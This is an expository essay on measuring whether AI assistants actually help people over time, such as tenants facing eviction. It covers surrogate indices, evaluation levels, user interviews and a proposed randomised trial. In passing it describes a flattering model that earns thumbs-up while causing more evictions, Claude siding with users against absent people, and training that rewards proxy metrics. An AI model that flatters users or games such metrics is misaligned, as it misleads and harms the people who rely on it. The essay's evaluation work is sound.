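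Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job programme from the 1980s. In Riverside County, the programme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They tried to predict that result from the first six quarters in Riverside and the records of 13,725 people in three other places. The index gave 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's effect faded. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points.

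The early measures in this test were employment, earnings and welfare payments, so the researchers were largely using early employment to predict later employment. A thumbs-up is much less closely related to whether someone keeps their flat.

Suppose a company's records suggest that a tenant's chance of keeping her flat is 50%, plus 10 points if she sends the letter and 20 points if she presses thumbs-up. The company then tests a flattering model that tells every tenant she has a strong case. The share who send the letter rises from 70% to 80%, and the share who press thumbs-up rises from 60% to 90%. The index predicts a gain of

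10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.3 = 7 points.

In reality, many of these tenants owe the money, their landlords go to court, and the share who keep their flats falls from 69% to 60%. In the old records, tenants mostly pressed thumbs-up for sound letters, so thumbs-ups were associated with good results. Flattery gets a thumbs-up even when the letter isn't sound. It also makes the letters more aggressive, and neither early measure captures how that affects the landlord.

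Athey and colleagues describe the same failure in advertising. Clicks may predict sales when advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who don't want the product. They suggest adding measures such as how long people stay on the seller's website. For tenants, a good measure to add would be whether the landlord agreed to a payment plan within two weeks, since the assistant can't produce that by pleasing the tenant. Suppose the company's index now gives 5 points for sending the letter, 10 for a thumbs-up and 40 for an agreement. If the flattering model cuts the share of tenants with an agreement from 50% to 20%, the predicted change is 0.5 + 3 − 12 = −8.5 points, which is close to the truth.

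The company would only know to add this measure if it already suspected the problem. Athey and colleagues show how to bound the error without knowing exactly how much of the effect bypasses the early measures, but someone has to choose a maximum for that part. If the chosen maximum is 3 points, the estimate is wrong by at most 3 points, provided that the maximum is correct and the past records still apply.

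Online platforms have tried for years to predict long-term effects from short-term data. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from technology companies. The participants thought short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. For example, in 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data.

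Short-term effects reversed more often when companies changed the quality of what users saw. Facebook removed several quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Flattery is also a change in quality that people enjoy at first, so the reassuring average from Netflix may not apply to it.

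The platforms' long-term outcome was usually also something like activity or revenue. A user who comes back every day for bad advice counts as a success by that standard. Sigerson and colleagues showed how well early activity predicts later activity, but later activity is much easier to predict than whether a tenant keeps her home.

The workshop's participants also warned about metric gaming. If users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team may start sending everyone a notification on day 7, and activity that day then stops predicting activity on day 60. They concluded that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", because even a company that mostly relies on predictions needs at least a few such experiments to check those predictions.

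### Four levels of evaluation

Charities that build AI tools for poor countries face the same choice between quick tests and slow ones. The Agency Fund, which runs an accelerator for such charities, developed a four-level scheme with several partners. Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets it out in detail, with a minimum that every organisation should manage. Applied to an assistant for tenants, it might look like this:

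| Level | Question | Who leads | Minimum | For tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the system perform as intended? | Engineers | 30 to 50 test cases, expert review, a safety measure | Do housing lawyers approve the letters? |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | Product managers | Counts of first and repeated use, a trial of improvements | Do tenants finish a letter? |
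| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | User researchers | One measure of behaviour, one short survey, one warning sign of harm | Do they send it before the deadline? |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve their lives? | Economists and other social scientists, ideally with outside evaluators | A comparison group and a fixed version, or a few | Do they keep their homes? |

Raters and model judges measure level 1, thumbs-up buttons mostly measure level 2, and delayed verdicts measure levels 3 and 4. The scheme is useful mainly because it stops a team from presenting a good result at one level as a good result at the next. For instance, the playbook warns that students can use a tutoring app heavily without learning.

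Level 2 fits a tenant rather badly, since one good letter may be all she needs. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* instead frames the level as whether the product leads to "meaningful interactions", which is a better test but harder to measure.

The partners also differ over the order of evaluation. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders not to demand impact trials too early. A trial of a tool that still makes up laws would waste money and might hurt people. IDinsight, a research organisation that helped to publish the playbook, prefers a cycle in which a team runs an impact trial once the tool works as expected, improves the tool with quick experiments on early measures, and runs a new impact trial when enough has changed.

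The cycle seems better for an assistant that millions of people already use. The playbook suggests building a surrogate index at level 3, but a team can't check the index without some level 4 results, which an early trial would supply.

### What companies have asked users

AI companies have begun to ask people about what happens outside the chat. Anthropic (2025) had a version of Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each because, it said, its earlier tools showed only what happened inside conversations. In the general sample of 1,000 workers, 86% said AI saved them time. Comparing the interviews with Anthropic's records of Claude conversations also revealed a discrepancy. In the interviews, 65% said AI mainly worked alongside them rather than doing tasks for them, but the records showed a nearly even split. The samples differed, and people may rework an answer after the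 chat ends, so the interviews may be as accurate as the records.

That same month, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, six times the 13,200 in the trial above. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they most wanted from it. Anthropic notes that these were active users who had already found Claude valuable, and that the interview asked about hopes before concerns. People who had tried Claude and given up were probably missing.

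Some of the answers were judgments that people reached only later, which feedback buttons don't collect. A South Korean user had turned to Claude when a friendship became strained, and had felt understood, but later called turning to Claude "a stupid choice" because it had cost them the friend. Because people volunteered for the interview, it can't show how common such cases are. It also can't show whether the friendship would have survived without Claude.

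Anthropic acknowledges in its study of personal guidance that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked, and it proposes interviewing users after they have received advice. It also announced a study of how Claude affects the well-being of a small group of users over time. Since April 2026 it has run a monthly survey of users about AI and the economy, and it published the first findings in June. These are steps towards delayed verdicts, but a monthly survey without a comparison group can't measure benefit.

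OpenAI has published less. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but gives no method or results. The company says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, and that it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Both measures can be sensible, since someone may make many short, useful visits, but neither shows whether the person got the result they needed, such as whether the tenant kept her flat.

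The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that wants the public to have more influence over AI, surveys people regardless of whether they use a particular product. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds of questions, held every other month, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Each round has about 1,000 participants, chosen to represent the world's population. The surveys can show whether trust in chatbots is rising, and they include people a company's own survey would miss. They aren't designed to connect a particular answer from an assistant with what happened to the person who got it.

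Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project both publish their findings, so participants can read them if they look. Anthropic also released the transcripts of its 1,250 interviews with professionals, with the participants' consent, and says it uses such research to change Claude. Neither organisation's published account describes reporting back to the people who answered, which Keystone considers the most important step. Anthropic could do this easily, because it can show a message to every user it interviewed.

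### Consent, bystanders and hidden work

A recipient's later judgment is most useful when the company can link it to the conversation, but that link is also the most sensitive part, because a tenant's chat may contain her debts, her address and a complaint about a relative. Anthropic collects account data along with interview answers, and it said it would use the December 2025 answers for research, to improve its models and for publication. A tenant might be willing to answer questions about the letter but not want the company to train its models on details of her eviction. The company should ask separately for permission to contact her, to link her answers to the chat and to train on them, and it should make clear that refusing won't affect her access.

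Stronger privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. In Anthropic's research tool, Claude sorts conversations into categories, and researchers see only the totals. This protects users, but *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories that nobody can check against the conversations.

An assistant's answers also affect people other than the user. When a user describes a quarrel, Claude has only that user's account, and Anthropic found that Claude sometimes simply agreed that the absent person was in the wrong. A follow-up survey of users wouldn't reveal the harm if they still believed this. Nor could the company contact a tenant's landlord without revealing that the tenant had asked for help.

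A study could instead offer the assistant in some towns and not others, then compare eviction records and advice centre waiting times between towns. That would show whether the tenants who used it gained at the expense of those who didn't, for example by filling up the court's schedule. This design needs more people, because tenants in one town share the same courts and housing market. With *m* tenants in each town whose results correlate at *r*, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For 100 tenants per town and a correlation of 0.01, that is almost double.

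Recipients may not see much of the work an AI agent does for them. If an agent fills in court forms and negotiates by email, the tenant may see only a message that it has finished. She could check everything, but as a security researcher told Anthropic's interviewer, having to confirm every detail defeats the purpose of using an agent. Her verdict after six weeks would cover the result but not mistakes that hadn't yet caused trouble, so experts would have to inspect a random sample of the agent's work. If 2% of jobs contain a serious hidden error, inspecting 150 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Estimating the rate precisely would take many more.

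Finally, the company would be grading itself, and a favourable result from the company alone might convince few people. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use its research tool to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the groups were free to publish unwelcome results.

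This is an improvement, though Anthropic chose the groups and found the arrangement slow and expensive. The groups also studied conversations rather than asking users what happened next. One of them, METR, is having Claude guess how long tasks would have taken without AI, to estimate how much time coding agents save. Claude's guesses correlated with real completion times from an earlier study, but they could still all be too high, which would exaggerate the time saved.

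### A design for the tenant

The trial could take place at an advice line, since many tenants would otherwise ring one. Suppose a housing charity can't give every caller an adviser the same day. Everyone who has to wait gets the usual leaflet and a call back, and the charity also offers the assistant to a randomly chosen half of them. This measures what the assistant adds without taking away help anyone would otherwise have had.

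The charity and a university should run the trial, with the AI company supplying a fixed version of the assistant. They should publish the plan beforehand. The main outcome could be whether the landlord had forced the tenant out after six weeks, so that a tenant who chose to move somewhere cheaper wouldn't count as a failure. Interviewers from the university would ask both groups the same questions:

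| When | What to ask | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | What does the letter demand, and by when? What would you do without more help? | To check that the groups are alike and learn what the alternative is |
| After one week | Did you reply? What did the landlord say? | To collect early measures for a surrogate index |
| After six weeks | Are you still in the flat? If not, did you choose to leave? What do you owe? Was any advice wrong? | To measure the outcome and find mistakes |
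| After six months | Where do you live now? Can you afford it? Would you handle it the same way again? | To find out whether staying was a good idea |

The interviewers should ask tenants for facts first and what they think of the help last, so that gratitude or anger is less likely to affect the facts they report. With permission, the university could also look in court records for tenants who stop answering, though a tenant who moves out after a threat may never appear there.

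To detect a difference of five percentage points from a starting level of 70%, the trial needs about 1,320 final answers in each group. If 80% of tenants answer, it has to recruit 1,650 per group, or 3,300 in all. At 50 suitable callers a day, recruitment takes 66 days, so the six-week results would be complete after about four months. Four five-minute surveys at the rate Wu and colleagues paid would cost about $14,000, and the staff would cost much more. A five-point difference is still ambitious, because if only 60% of those offered the assistant use it, it has to improve those users' results by more than eight points.

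Once the results were in, the charity would text participants a short summary, ask whether it matched their experience, and tell them what the company had agreed to change.

### Uses in evaluation

The trial could support a claim such as "offering this assistant to tenants waiting for an adviser prevented four evictions per hundred tenants within six weeks". It would not show how well the assistant works for tenants who never ring a charity, or for people with medical questions.

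Finding out whether the assistant works better for some tenants than others takes a larger trial. If half the callers really owe the money and half don't, detecting a five-point difference between the effects on the two groups would take four times as many people, or 13,200. The charity could probably only look for large differences and treat them as hints.

The trial could also test cheaper ways of judging an assistant. With a third group of 1,650 tenants, the charity could offer some tenants a candid version of the assistant and others a bolder one. The company would rank the two versions using raters, model judges and the tenants' own thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, then check which rankings favored the version with fewer evictions. One match would prove little, because guessing would be right half the time. But a judge that confidently preferred the version that led to more evictions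 would have failed an important test.

### Uses in training

The trial would produce very little training data. The assistant group would yield about 1,320 final results, compared with the 20,281 pairs of answers in *WildFeedback*, and each result would depend heavily on the landlord.

The results would be more useful for choosing what to train for. If the candid version prevented more evictions, the company could change the rubric for its raters and model judges so they stopped preferring bold letters. It could also correct the simulated landlords in hindsight training if they backed down more often than real ones. It could turn mistakes that tenants reported, such as a wrong deadline, into new test cases straight away.

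The company might want to reward the assistant for a high surrogate index, since the early measures arrive within two weeks and far more tenants could supply them. But training would then favor behavior that raises those measures even if it doesn't help tenants, such as pressing them to accept any payment plan the landlord will sign, including one they can't afford. The company should at least keep the six-week and six-month answers out of training, so that it can still use them to detect such behavior.
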